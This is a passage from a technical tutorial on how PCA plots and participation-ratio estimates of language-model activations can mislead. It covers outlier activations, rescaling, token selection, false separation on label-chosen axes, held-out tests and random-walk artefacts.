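Llama has these outliers too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, applied PCA to the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The first component's share of the variance, p₁, ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. Since the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/p₁², it was at most about 2 in all ten models. Li and Subramani probably saw no spike because they recorded activations only at the words they were studying, while Llama's extreme values occur at the marker that opens each input.

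A high variance share can therefore be misleading. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, these accounted for 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The same applies to a PCA plot. If the first component holds 97% of the variance and the second holds 0.1%, the plot shows 97.1% of the total but only about 3% of the variance outside the first component, so the caption should give both figures.

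Deleting the outlier as measurement error may remove something the model depends on. Vemula notes earlier work in which setting even the largest few massive activations to zero made a model collapse. Researchers disagree about whether the outliers are necessary or a by-product of the architecture. Vemula built transformers with a protected channel from which the model reads its answer, so that it would not have to form a stable channel of its own. The outlier reappeared in the protected channel, smaller than in a standard transformer but more concentrated on the first token. Pressure to write to the channel sparingly concentrated it further. This is evidence that the outlier does something useful, though only from models with up to 290 million parameters. An analyst who removes the outlier should state that the analysis covers only the rest of the activation.

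### Removing, clipping and rescaling

The common remedies can give very different results. Suppose 200 ordinary coordinates each have a variance of 1, and one outlier coordinate has a variance of 3,800, or 95% of the total. The outlier might be about 620 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest, or it might follow a normal distribution across inputs. Before any remedy is applied, the PR is 1.1 in both cases.

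| Treatment | PR if the outlier affects 1% of inputs | PR if it varies on every input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Remove the coordinate | 200 | 200 |
| Clip it to between −10 and 10 | 201 | 9.9 |
| Standardise every coordinate | 201 | 201 |
| Scale every activation to length 1 | 200 | 1.7 |

Removing the outlier coordinate leaves the other coordinates unchanged, so the result is easy to interpret. Projecting out the first principal component, as Delisle and Tan do, is nearly equivalent when that component lies mostly along the outlier coordinate. In data without an outlier, it would discard the direction of largest variation.

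Clipping keeps the coordinate but limits its range, so the result depends on the limit. With limits of ±100 instead of ±10, the PR in the first case would be about 9, not 201. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* instead excludes whole activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. That works when a few inputs cause the problem, but not when the coordinate is large for all inputs.

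Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, looks safest in the table only because the 200 ordinary coordinates started with equal variances. If ten of them had a variance of 1 and the other 190 had 0.001, the PR of the ordinary part would be about 10 before standardising and 200 after, because the nearly constant coordinates would then count as much as the active ones. The result also depends on the choice of axes, which is awkward in a residual stream, where the model can represent something along any direction.

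Scaling activations to unit length keeps only their directions. This handles a few enormous activations well, because each becomes the same length as the rest. It works badly when an outlier dimension varies from input to input, because most activations then point almost entirely along that dimension's axis, in one direction or the other.

Both clipping and unit scaling can also create clusters. In the second case, the outlier coordinate starts as a smooth bell curve with one peak in the middle. Clipping puts 87% of the inputs at −10 or 10. After unit scaling, the points are about eleven times as dense at 0.9 and −0.9 as at zero. A PCA plot of either version would show two clusters at opposite ends. Clusters that appear only after rescaling may therefore be a product of it.

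Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted activations from many layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA together. They scaled each activation vector to length 1 because the longer vectors in later layers obscured other differences. When they plotted token positions instead, scaling barely changed the GPT-2 plot and made the LLaMA plot slightly clearer.

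The UMAP plots use cosine distance, which also ignores vector length. A few points with unusual directions could still squeeze the other points into a small area, as happened in three of the six LLaMA runs shown.

### Centring

PCA normally subtracts the average activation first. Without this step, the "variance" along a direction also includes the squared distance of the average from the origin in that direction, and the first component tends to point towards the average. In the four-input example from the start, skipping this step changes the eigenvalues from 8 and 2 to about 48.9 and 2.1, and the PR from 1.47 to 1.08. The first component's share rises from 80% to 96%, although the distances between the four points are unchanged.

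Ning and colleagues leave the data uncentred so that the origin keeps its place in the plot. This is reasonable for a plot, but the resulting variance shares are not comparable with those of ordinary PCA. Schaeffer and colleagues centred their text embeddings before computing the PR and the effective rank. When they repeated the analysis without centring, all five rewordings of the prompt still scored above the original, but the values were smaller because the direction of the mean dominated the spectrum.

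The average to subtract should also be taken over inputs, so that each coordinate has an average of zero. Chun and colleagues show that subtracting each activation's own average over its coordinates instead gives a different PR.

### Which tokens go into the matrix

Ning and colleagues found that the first token's activation was far longer than those at other positions in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA. In LLaMA, most entries in the vocabulary produced a very long activation when they came first, not just the special marker that normally opens an input. Deleting the marker would probably move the outlier to the first word. It is safer to run the model with its usual marker and discard the activation at that position afterwards.

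Excluding the first position can greatly change the estimate. When Delisle and Tan did this, the first component's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, which raises the upper limit on the participation ratio from about 1.06 to about 1,100. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share was still 99.7% after the exclusion. Comparing the first component's share before and after the exclusion shows which of these patterns a model follows.

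The choice of tokens may also explain why two studies seem to contradict each other. Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence and found that Llama 3's PR rose towards the middle layers. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled token activations and found a bottleneck in the middle layers of all eight models, including two Llama models. Massive activations are strongest in the middle layers, so a pooled sample that includes the first token would have a very low PR there. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different texts, but an analyst can test it by leaving out the first token.

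Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the outlier either. If the first token has a value of 1,000 on some coordinate and the others are near zero, the average is about 10 for a text of 100 tokens and 5 for a text of 200. Length then becomes a large source of variation between texts. A PCA plot could separate short texts from long ones. If true statements happened to be shorter than false ones, the plot could appear to separate truth from falsehood.

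### Averages, groups and pooled data

Researchers often average activations over many inputs or responses before applying PCA, for example to get one "persona vector" for each character a model can play. If each average covers m independent responses, averaging divides the variance contributed by differences within a group by m. With enough responses, almost all the remaining variance comes from differences between groups. The plot becomes cleaner, but it no longer shows how much the groups overlap. In Claude's character-count data, for example, six components captured 95% of the variance among 150 averages, not among individual tokens.

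The pattern in a plot also depends on what is averaged. Ning and colleagues fitted PCA to all the activations but plotted only averages. Averaging over texts revealed a wavy pattern of token positions in GPT-2, while averaging over positions removed it and left differences between texts and layers. The percentages of variance from such a PCA describe all the activations, not the plotted averages, so a caption has to specify which of these a percentage refers to.

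A study of grouped data can report three different PRs. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models each write 50 metaphors on a topic. They computed the PR of each model's responses and averaged it across models, the PR of the 15 models' average responses, and the PR of all 750 responses together.

| Average over 12 topics | Within models | Between model averages | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR | 9.3 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
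| Effective rank | 17.4 | 6.5 | 43.7 |

The effective ranks show that the first two PRs nearly add up to the third only by coincidence. When the groups are of equal size, the pooled covariance matrix is the sum of the average within-group matrix and the between-group matrix. The PR of this sum depends on how far the two matrices share directions. Pooling raised the PR here because different models varied in partly different directions.

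Pooling can also lower the PR. The two round groups from the previous section, 20 units apart in 100 dimensions, had a pooled PR of 3.9. Their within-group PR is 100, and their between-group PR is 1 because the two averages differ along a single line. Reporting only the pooled PR would suggest that the data are nearly flat, even though each group spreads across all 100 dimensions.

The three figures also come from different sample sizes. Each within-model PR was computed from 50 responses, and the pooled PR from 750. Correcting for sample size with the Gaussian formula raises the within-model value from 9.3 to about 11 and the pooled value from 13.8 to about 14, so roughly half of the gap between them comes from sample size. Drawing 50 responses at random from the pool would make the comparison fairer. By the same formula, their PR would be about 11, compared with 9.3 for a single model.

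## Choosing the axes of the plot

A linear plot shows two or three perpendicular directions of the full space and drops the rest. The leading principal components keep the most variance of any such choice, so an upper limit on their share of the variance applies to every linear plot. The participation ratio (PR) gives such a limit, which is low for many sets of activations.

### The ceiling on a linear plot

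Let S be the variance share of the first k components together. When k shares add up to S, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, in which case it is S²/k. The squares of all the shares add up to 1/PR, which cannot be less than the sum over the first k. So S²/k ≤ 1/PR, or

S ≤ √(k/PR)

The first component's share, p₁, is at least 1/PR, because each squared share pᵢ² is at most p₁pᵢ and these products add up to p₁.

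| PR | First component, at least | Two-dimensional plot, at most | Three-dimensional plot, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 61% |
| 50 | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 10% | 12% |

Adding a third axis to a two-dimensional plot raises the maximum share of variance it can show by a factor of only 1.22. For data with a participation ratio (PR) of 200, that maximum rises from 10% to about 12%, so a three-dimensional plot still leaves out most of the variance.

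Most plots show less of the variance than the ceiling allows. A plot reaches the ceiling only if its components have equal variances and the rest of the variance is spread very thinly. In the earlier spectrum with one share of 0.5 and 1,000 shares of 0.0005, the PR is 4.00 and the first component is at its ceiling of 50%. A two-dimensional plot of the same data shows 50.05% of the variance, but its ceiling is 71%. The ceiling is therefore useful mainly when a paper gives a PR and a plot but no variance shares.

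The share of variance in a plot also limits the participation ratio (PR). If k components hold a share S of the variance, the PR is at most k/S². In the review by de Bodt and colleagues, a two-dimensional plot of mouse brain cells held 49.1% of the variance, so the PR of those data is at most 8.3. Their two-dimensional Wikipedia plot held only 6.6%, so the PR can be as high as 459.

A plot's variance share is also the share of the mean squared pairwise distance that the plot retains. For two inputs drawn at random, the average squared difference along any direction is twice the variance along it. Summing over perpendicular directions gives an average squared distance of twice the total variance in the full space and twice the plotted variance in the plot. In the four-input example from the start, the squared distances of the six pairs add up to 160 in the full space and 128 along the first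 component, which is 80% of the full sum.

This is an average, and individual pairs can differ a lot from it. On the first component, A and D are as far apart as they are in the full space, while A and B land on the same point. Projection can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so two points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in a PCA plot. Points that touch in the plot could be any distance apart in the full space.

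When the PR is high, the plot also exaggerates the relative differences in distance between points. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the squared distances is √(2/PR) times their mean. With a PR of 200, this is 10% of the mean, so all the points are roughly equally far apart. In a plot of two components with equal variance, it is 100% of the mean, so some pairs look close together and others far apart.

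### Four small transformers with a known answer

Researchers can rarely check whether a plot has enough dimensions, because they usually don't know what shape the activations should have. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a case where theory predicts the shape. They trained one-layer transformers, with 64 coordinates per activation, on sequences from a random process called Mess3. The process moves between three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out how probable each hidden state is. These three probabilities sum to 1, so the observer's belief is a point in a triangle. A network that predicts the next token well needs to keep track of this point.

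Two parameters define each version of Mess3, the probability x of moving to each of the other two states and the probability α that a state emits its own favoured token. Piotrowski and colleagues ran every possible sequence of up to ten tokens through each network and published the cumulative variance shares. The PRs and ceilings below follow from those shares.

| Final activations | 1st component | 2nd | 3rd | PR | First two together | Ceiling for two |
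|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.15, α = 0.2 | 96.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.08 | 98.3% | 100% |
| x = 0.5, α = 0.2 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 11.0% | 2.09 | 85.9% | 98% |
| x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | 49.5% | 27.3% | 21.3% | 2.74 | 76.8% | 85% |
| x = 0.5, α = 0.6 | 46.0% | 25.0% | 17.6% | 3.26 | 71.0% | 78% |

The network with a PR of 1.08 needs a two-dimensional plot, even though a single line would keep 96% of the mean squared distance. A line cannot show a triangle, and predicting the next token takes both of the triangle's coordinates. The effective rank, about 1.2, is also too close to 1 to show that a second axis is needed.

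The spectrum is also odd for a network that stores a triangle. The three hidden states are interchangeable in Mess3, so the beliefs vary equally in every direction within the triangle's plane. A network that stored only an undistorted triangle would have two equal nonzero eigenvalues and a PR of 2. Here the first eigenvalue is 46 times the second. Either the network has greatly stretched the triangle in one direction, or the first component represents something else and the triangle lies mostly in the second and third.

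The second explanation seems more likely. At α = 1/3 the tokens would carry no information about the hidden state, and at 0.2 they carry little, so the beliefs barely change. The networks also add a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and position could easily account for more variance than such small changes in belief. A researcher could easily test this guess by fitting a linear map from the components to the known beliefs, with and without the first component, and measuring how much accuracy is lost. If the guess is right, a standard plot of components one and two would show the triangle edge-on, and the informative plot would be of components two and three.

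In the network with a PR of 3.26, the first two components hold 71% of the variance, and the most they could hold at that PR is 78%. The third component brings the total to 88.6%, so a three-dimensional plot is worthwhile.

Piotrowski and colleagues sometimes rotated the principal axes slightly to align them with directions given by the theory. This is reasonable when a theory determines the directions in advance and the caption mentions the rotation. Without such a theory, rotating the axes by hand until a shape appears can turn up shapes in noise.

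### When the second and third eigenvalues are close

A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps the first two principal components and drops the rest. If the second and third components have equal eigenvalues, the data have the same variance along every direction in the plane these two components span, so any of those directions could equally well be the second axis. The one that PCA returns, and therefore what the plot shows, depends on chance variation in the sample.

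For a large Gaussian sample of n inputs, the angle by which sampling error turns the second component towards the third has a standard deviation of about

√(λ₂λ₃/n) / (λ₂ − λ₃) radians

In the last row of the table above, the second and third components account for 25.0% and 17.6% of the variance. With these variances, the typical error would be 16 degrees for 100 independently drawn inputs and 5 degrees for 1,000. If the second eigenvalue were only 10% larger than the third, the error with 1,000 inputs would still be about 19 degrees. More generally, the Davis–Kahan theorem guarantees that the wider the gap between the eigenvalues, the less a given disturbance can turn the plane.

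Nearly equal first and second eigenvalues are harmless by comparison. The axes may rotate within the plane, but the plane itself doesn't change, so the plot rotates without changing the distances between points.

One way to check whether the plane is stable is to split the inputs in half at random, run PCA on each half, and project all the inputs onto both planes. If the two plots differ by more than a rotation or a reflection, the plane is unstable. Adding the third component usually makes the projection stable, provided the third eigenvalue is clearly larger than the fourth.

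When the spectrum has no clear early drop, a grid of pairwise panels is safer than a single plot. Ning and colleagues kept six principal components of GPT-2 and LLaMA activations, averaged over texts and layers, and plotted all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, the pattern of token positions was visible in every panel. In LLaMA, the early components showed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, but later pairs showed only a featureless cloud. A single plot of the first two components would have shown a clear pattern in both models and hidden that GPT-2's pattern extends over many more dimensions.

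Each panel is still a two-dimensional projection, so it can distort the distances between groups. Four groups whose averages are all equally far apart form a tetrahedron, and no flat panel can show all six distances as equal. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had four groups of this kind in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. They asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to find out which of four buttons was biased, and recorded its activations in each round. They averaged the activations by round, choice and reasoning level before running PCA. The first four components accounted for more than 60% of the variance in these averages, so by the formula above, the PR of the averages is at most 11.

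Their main plot shows the path of the activations during one game, and an appendix gives the pairwise views. They measured the distance from each round's activation to the average for each button in all 2,880 dimensions. In the example game, the evidence began to favour button A over button C around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the nearest average changed from C to B in round 12 and was A from round 14 on. With low effort, it stayed at C. These results don't depend on the choice of axes, so the plot is needed only to illustrate them.

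Sometimes it is best not to use a scatter plot. If the PR is 200, six components account for at most 17% of the variance, so even all 15 pairwise plots of them would not give a fair overview. A plot of the spectrum and a histogram of full-space distances are more informative. A scatter plot can still be useful for such data if the question concerns one particular direction, which usually means using labels to choose the axis.

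### Axes chosen with labels

PCA can miss the difference between true and false statements, as the four-input example showed. One remedy is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and use the result as an axis. This difference-of-means axis is common in work on language models, but it can separate the two classes in the plot even when the labels are random.

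If both groups have n points drawn from the same Gaussian distribution with total variance T, their averages still differ by chance. Each average has 1/n of the variance of a single point, so the difference between the averages has a mean squared length of 2T/n. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows that the gap between the groups on the axis joining their averages is the length of this difference. The gap is therefore about √(2T/n), and chance differences in every dimension add to it.

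The spread within each group comes from only one direction, the axis itself. A chance difference tends to point towards high-variance directions, so the variance along it is roughly the average of the eigenvalues weighted by the eigenvalues themselves. That average is (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)/T, or T/PR. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

false gap ≈ √(2T/n) / √(T/PR) = √(2 PR/n) standard deviations

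| PR | 50 points per group | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 4,096 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The bottom row is the extreme case for Llama-3.1-8B, with equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions. Real activations have a much lower PR, but even a PR of 100 gives a false gap of two standard deviations with 50 statements per group, which is enough for a threshold on the axis to label most of the plotted points correctly. If the groups have different sizes, 2/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so the size of the gap depends mostly on the smaller group, and adding statements only to the larger one soon does little to reduce it.

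The axis also accounts for very little of the variance. With random labels, its share is about 1/PR, or 1% when the PR is 100. A plot can therefore show two well-separated groups along an axis that contributes almost nothing to the distances between the points.

Trained classifiers have the same problem. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The samples were very well separated on the classifier's axis, even though both came from the same distribution.

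Axes fitted to the averages of three or more groups can also show clusters that don't exist in the data. Biologists who compare the shapes of bones often run PCA on the group averages and plot the individual specimens on the resulting axes. *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* (Bookstein, 2019) applies this method to 30 points drawn from a single Gaussian in 300 dimensions and divided arbitrarily into three groups of ten. The plot showed three cleanly separated groups at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. The formula gives a distance of about 7.7 standard deviations between any two of the averages. The triangle appeared in all twelve repeats, but with a different orientation each time, because the PCA's two eigenvalues were nearly equal.

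With four groups, the two-dimensional plot looked less regular, as if some groups were more closely related than others. Adding a third axis showed that the group averages formed a nearly regular tetrahedron. Bookstein also warns that when group sizes vary widely, the smallest group tends to end up alone at the end of an axis. In a plot of persona vectors or topics, a reader could easily mistake this effect of group size for a finding about the group itself.

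A low PR gives some protection against false separation between groups. In *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) simulated groups with no real differences, using covariances from real measurements of marmot jaws and vervet monkey skulls. Ten components accounted for 90% of the variance in the marmot data, compared with 56 for the vervet data. The false separation was weaker with the marmot covariances, as expected from the formula.

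An analyst can get this protection by reducing the data to a few principal components before using the labels. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review, used data from 100 men and 100 women and split the women arbitrarily into two groups of 50. On axes through the group averages, the two groups of women appeared separated. They were less separated when the data were first reduced to four components, and about 75% of people were still classified correctly by sex. However, the reduction can discard a real difference that lies in a low-variance direction.

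### The held-out check

Choosing the axis with some of the labelled inputs and plotting the others avoids false separation. A chance difference between the group averages in one half of the data does not carry over to the other half, so with random labels the held-out groups overlap. With 50 held-out points per group, their averages should differ by zero, give or take 0.2 standard deviations. Recent work on language models often does this. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) computes its difference-of-means axis from the training split only, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses held-out cross-validation to evaluate an axis in a 1,024-dimensional space.

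When labelled inputs are scarce, a common compromise is to leave out one point at a time, compute the axes from the rest and plot the omitted point on them. Cardini and Polly (2020), in *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, tested this method on three groups of 40 points with no real differences between the groups and up to 720 variables. The method removed nearly all the false separation from the plots. But significance tests on the leave-one-out positions still found a difference in 15% to 25% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. Tests in the full space had the correct rate.

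The test is misleading because the positions are not independent. Each pair of points counts twice, once when the first point is left out and once when the second is. For two groups, this makes the gap vary √2 times as much as it would if the positions were independent, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 17%. Similarly, swapping the two halves of a split sample doesn't provide a second independent test, because both gaps depend on the dot product of the same two mean differences.

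Wei and colleagues offer a test that uses all the data. It shuffles the labels, computes a new axis from the shuffled labels, measures the gap between the groups on that axis and repeats this many times. The real gap counts as evidence only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. The axis must be recomputed each time, because otherwise overfitting would inflate only the real gap. On a difference-of-means axis, the gap equals the distance between the groups' averages in the full space, so the result doesn't depend on the plot. The R package *diproperm* (2020) implements the procedure.

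Two classes can differ even if held-out points show no gap between them, because the axis may be a poor estimate. Suppose the true averages are two standard deviations apart in 100 dimensions of equal variance. With 50 points per group, the random error in the estimated difference is as long as the real difference, so the axis is off by about 45 degrees. The gap along this axis is 2.8 standard deviations for the points used to choose it and 1.4 for held-out points. In 4,096 dimensions, the same real difference gives gaps of 13.0 and 0.3.

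Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, make a similar argument about tests for social bias in language models. If a small test finds nothing, they argue, the auditor should call the test underpowered rather than call the model unbiased. They measure class separation after rescaling the activations to have the same variance in every direction. This raises the PR to the full number of dimensions d, which removes the protection of a low PR. An estimate from the same data used to choose the axis is then too high by an amount that grows with d/n, so they use held-out data.

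The choice of inputs also matters. Hai and Li found almost perfect separation for pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". But if only 30% of the texts contain a marker like "he" or "she", then by their formula a probe can rank a random text from one class above a random text from the other at most about 75% of the time, however far apart the marked texts are. A plot of matched pairs is therefore weak evidence of how separate the classes would look in ordinary text.

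An axis can also separate held-out data for a trivial reason. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a published axis built from 204 questions, each with two versions that differ in the answer letter. Randomly flipping the sign of each question's difference destroys the axis's meaning, yet axes made this way reached 70% to 116% of the published scores on held-out items across eight combinations of model and prompt format. The two held-out classes differed so much in wording that a simple word-count classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Many directions would separate such classes, so the published axis's success on held-out data was weak evidence that it had the claimed meaning.

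### A decision procedure

1. Centre the activations, deal with outliers, and compute the spectrum and the PR. Record how much variance the first two and three components hold.
2. Work out how many dimensions the claimed shape needs. A flat ring or a triangle needs two, and four equally distant groups need three. Don't use fewer, however low the PR is.
3. Compare the last plotted eigenvalue with the next one, and repeat the PCA on random halves of the inputs. If the plane moves, add a third axis.
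4. If three components still don't give a stable picture, plot pairs of the first four to six. If even these hold less than about a third of the variance, show the spectrum and full-space distances instead. (The threshold is a rule of thumb.)
5. If the question is about labels, calculate the false gap, √(PR × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), before looking at the plot. Use a PR corrected for sample size, because an uncorrected one makes the false gap look too small.
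6. Choose the label axis on one half of the inputs and plot only the other half. For the vertical axis, use the leading principal component of what remains after removing the label axis.
7. Run the permutation test in the full space. Then plot the held-out inputs on a few axes computed from shuffled labels. If those axes separate the classes nearly as well, look for differences in length, format or wording before interpreting the original axis.

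## How PCA plots create false groups and hide real ones

A PCA plot can mislead even when its axes are stable. As the four-input example showed, clustered data can have the same covariance matrix as one smooth cloud, and therefore the same principal components, PR and effective rank.

### The same spectrum with and without clusters

Each row of this table describes two datasets with the same covariance. Distances are between group centres, measured in standard deviations within a group.

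| With clusters | Without clusters | PR | Effective rank | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups 6 apart, 1,000 dimensions | One slightly elongated Gaussian | 926 | 986 | 1.1% |
| 101 groups 10 apart, 100 dimensions | One round Gaussian | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| Two groups 632 apart, 1,000 dimensions | One very elongated Gaussian | 1.02 | 1.13 | 99% |

The two groups six standard deviations apart each have a variance of 1 in every dimension. Their centres lie 3 units either side of the overall average, which adds 3² = 9 to the variance along the line joining them. One eigenvalue is therefore 10 and the other 999 are 1, so the PR is 1,009²/(100 + 999), or 926. The separating axis has only 1% of the variance, but the groups are clearly separated along it. The density halfway between them is about 2% of the density at their centres, and a threshold there assigns 99.9% of points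 correctly.

Full-space distances would not reveal these groups either. The average squared distance is 2,000 for two points in the same group and 2,036 for two points in different groups, but individual values vary by about 89 around these averages, so a histogram of the distances would have a single peak. Someone who took the PR of 926 to mean that the data has no low-dimensional structure would miss a clean split that lies entirely along one coordinate.

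The 101 groups are all equally far from each other, so their centres spread evenly over 100 dimensions and every eigenvalue is the same. The PR would still be 100 if each group were almost a single point. A point is nearly always closest to its own group's centre, with fewer than one exception in 30,000. But a plane shows only 2% of the variance between the centres, so the typical distance between two centres falls from 10 to about 1.4. Each group still has a standard deviation of 1 in the plot, so the groups overlap too much to tell apart. No other plane separates the groups much better. An axis through two of the centres would keep those two 10 units apart, but the other 99 would land exactly halfway between them.

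In the last row, where the PR is close to 1, the points could form two distant groups or one continuous, elongated cloud. Here the plot can show which, because it captures 99% of the variance and a gap would be obvious.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate the same limit with three two-dimensional datasets: one Gaussian, several Gaussians and the outline of a dinosaur. All three have the same principal components. PCA describes the single Gaussian fully. The dinosaur's points were laid out along a single curve, but PCA returns two directions that are unrelated to it.

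### Samples too small to show the groups

With unlimited data, PCA would find the axis between the two groups in the first row, because the variance along it is ten times that along any other direction. Real datasets often have fewer samples than dimensions, and then chance alone produces directions of high variance. In 500 samples of pure noise with 1,000 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in each, the largest measured eigenvalue is about 5.8, so PCA may rank directions of noise above a real difference between groups.

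Whether it can do so changes abruptly at a threshold, which bears the names of Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who published the underlying result in 2005. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of d dimensions, there are n samples, and two equal groups are δ standard deviations apart. The groups add δ²/4 to the variance along their axis. For large n and d, the first component carries information about the axis only if

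δ²/4 > √(d/n), or equivalently δ > 2(d/n)^(1/4)

Below the threshold, the first component is essentially a random direction at right angles to the true axis. With 500 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is 2.4 standard deviations.

| True distance between groups | Largest measured eigenvalue | Angle between first component and true axis | Distance in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | about 90° | about 0 |
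| 3 | 6.1 | 56° | 1.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 40° | 3.1 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 27° | 5.4 |

Groups six apart are clearly visible in the plot, while groups two apart don't show up at all. The plot is misleading for groups three apart. PCA detects them in the sense that the first component leans towards the axis separating them, but they are only 1.7 apart in the plot, which is too close to produce two peaks, so they still look like one cloud. A visible dip between the groups requires a true distance of about 3.2.

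With labels, a difference-of-means axis fitted to the same 500 samples would classify about 72% of new points correctly when the groups are two units apart, even though the PCA plot shows no separation. A PCA plot without visible groups is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't represent a distinction.

Halving the threshold takes 16 times as many inputs, because it depends on the fourth root of their number. In the extreme case where all 4,096 of Llama's dimensions have equal variance, a PCA plot of 200 inputs would hide groups up to 4.3 standard deviations apart.

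Real activations have a lower PR, which makes detection easier. As a share of the total variance, the threshold that the difference between the groups must exceed is about 1/√(PR × n). For the 500 samples above, that is 0.14%. Groups six apart contribute 0.9%, which is above the threshold, and groups two apart contribute 0.1%, which is below it. When the eigenvalues are uneven, the formula gives only a rough minimum, because large components can also mix with the one that separates the groups. With a PR of 100 and 1,000 inputs, the minimum is about 0.3%.

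Even a difference that passes the threshold can be missing from the plot if other properties vary more. For example, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that word length was a "distractor" direction in Google's Gemma-2 models. It obscured relations between concepts, such as the parallelogram formed by man, woman, king and queen. These relations became much clearer after the researchers projected out the word-length direction.

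### Ordered data and the random walk

Independent draws from a Gaussian give a featureless blur under PCA, but plots of ordered data are more likely to mislead. Researchers often plot one input's activation after each layer, at each token of a text, or at each checkpoint saved during training, and connect the points in order. Successive points in such data tend to be close together, and this alone can produce a neat curve.

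A random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, is the simplest kind of ordered data with no pattern. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what PCA does to such a walk. When there are many more dimensions than steps, any two random steps are almost exactly perpendicular. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them, whatever directions the steps took. The PCA plot depends only on these distances, so nearly every such walk gives the same picture.

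The position along the k-th component follows a cosine wave with k half-cycles over the length of the walk, and the component's variance is proportional to 1/k². The numbers 1/k² add up to π²/6, so the variance shares are

pₖ = 6/(π²k²)

The first component has 60.8% of the variance and the second has 15.2%, for a total of 76%. The PR follows from another standard sum, since the numbers 1/k⁴ add up to π⁴/90:

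PR = (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 90/36 = 2.5

A thousand-step random walk in 10,000 dimensions has a participation ratio (PR) of 2.5 and an effective rank of 5.1. By either measure the data look low-dimensional, although the walk's steps are equally likely to go in any direction. A thousand independent points from a round Gaussian in the same space would have a measured PR of about 909.

A meaningful plot can also have numbers like these. Piotrowski and colleagues trained small transformers on Mess3, for which theory predicts a triangle of beliefs. One of these transformers had a PR of 2.74 and 76.8% of the variance in two components.

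The cosines determine the shape of the curve. Along the first component, the walk moves steadily from one side to the other. Along the second, it starts at one extreme, reaches the opposite extreme halfway through and comes back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these curves very closely. The result holds even if the steps aren't Gaussian or equally large in all directions, as long as their average is zero and they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

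The parabola also contains false groups. A cosine changes slowly near its extremes, so points crowd together at the two ends of the curve. If each of Llama's 32 layers added a random update of the same size, seven layers would fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot, seven in the rightmost tenth, and only two in the middle tenth. Every layer would be the same distance from the next in the full space, but a reader of the plot could easily conclude that the network has an early stage and a late stage with a quick transition between them.

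An empty strip between two groups in a linear plot reflects a real gap between the activations, because projection never lengthens a distance. If the strip contains a few points, the activations may instead form a continuous path that looks sparse there only because the plot shows that part side-on and other parts at an angle, where the points crowd together.

### Being misled by a walk

Vaintrob describes making this mistake in the post *The purposeful drunkard*. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery were running a sampler, a procedure that moves at random through the possible weights of a trained network. Every large-scale measurement indicated that the sampler was stable, but a plot of the top two components showed a strange regular shape. They concluded that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, and Vaintrob warned other researchers about the supposed drift. Vaintrob recognised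 the pattern only later, after running PCA on a plain random walk.

The post also mentions similar plots of activations from layer to layer. People had interpreted the curve as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and returns to its starting level. These behaviours match the first two cosines exactly. The mistake is especially easy to make with layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, just as a walk adds steps.

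The effect can appear with far fewer than a thousand dimensions. In Vaintrob's simulations, a five-dimensional walk looked random, but 250 points of a 25-dimensional walk looked suspiciously orderly. One commenter argues that the remedy is to use several independent walks, because a single path has a dominant first component regardless of its length.

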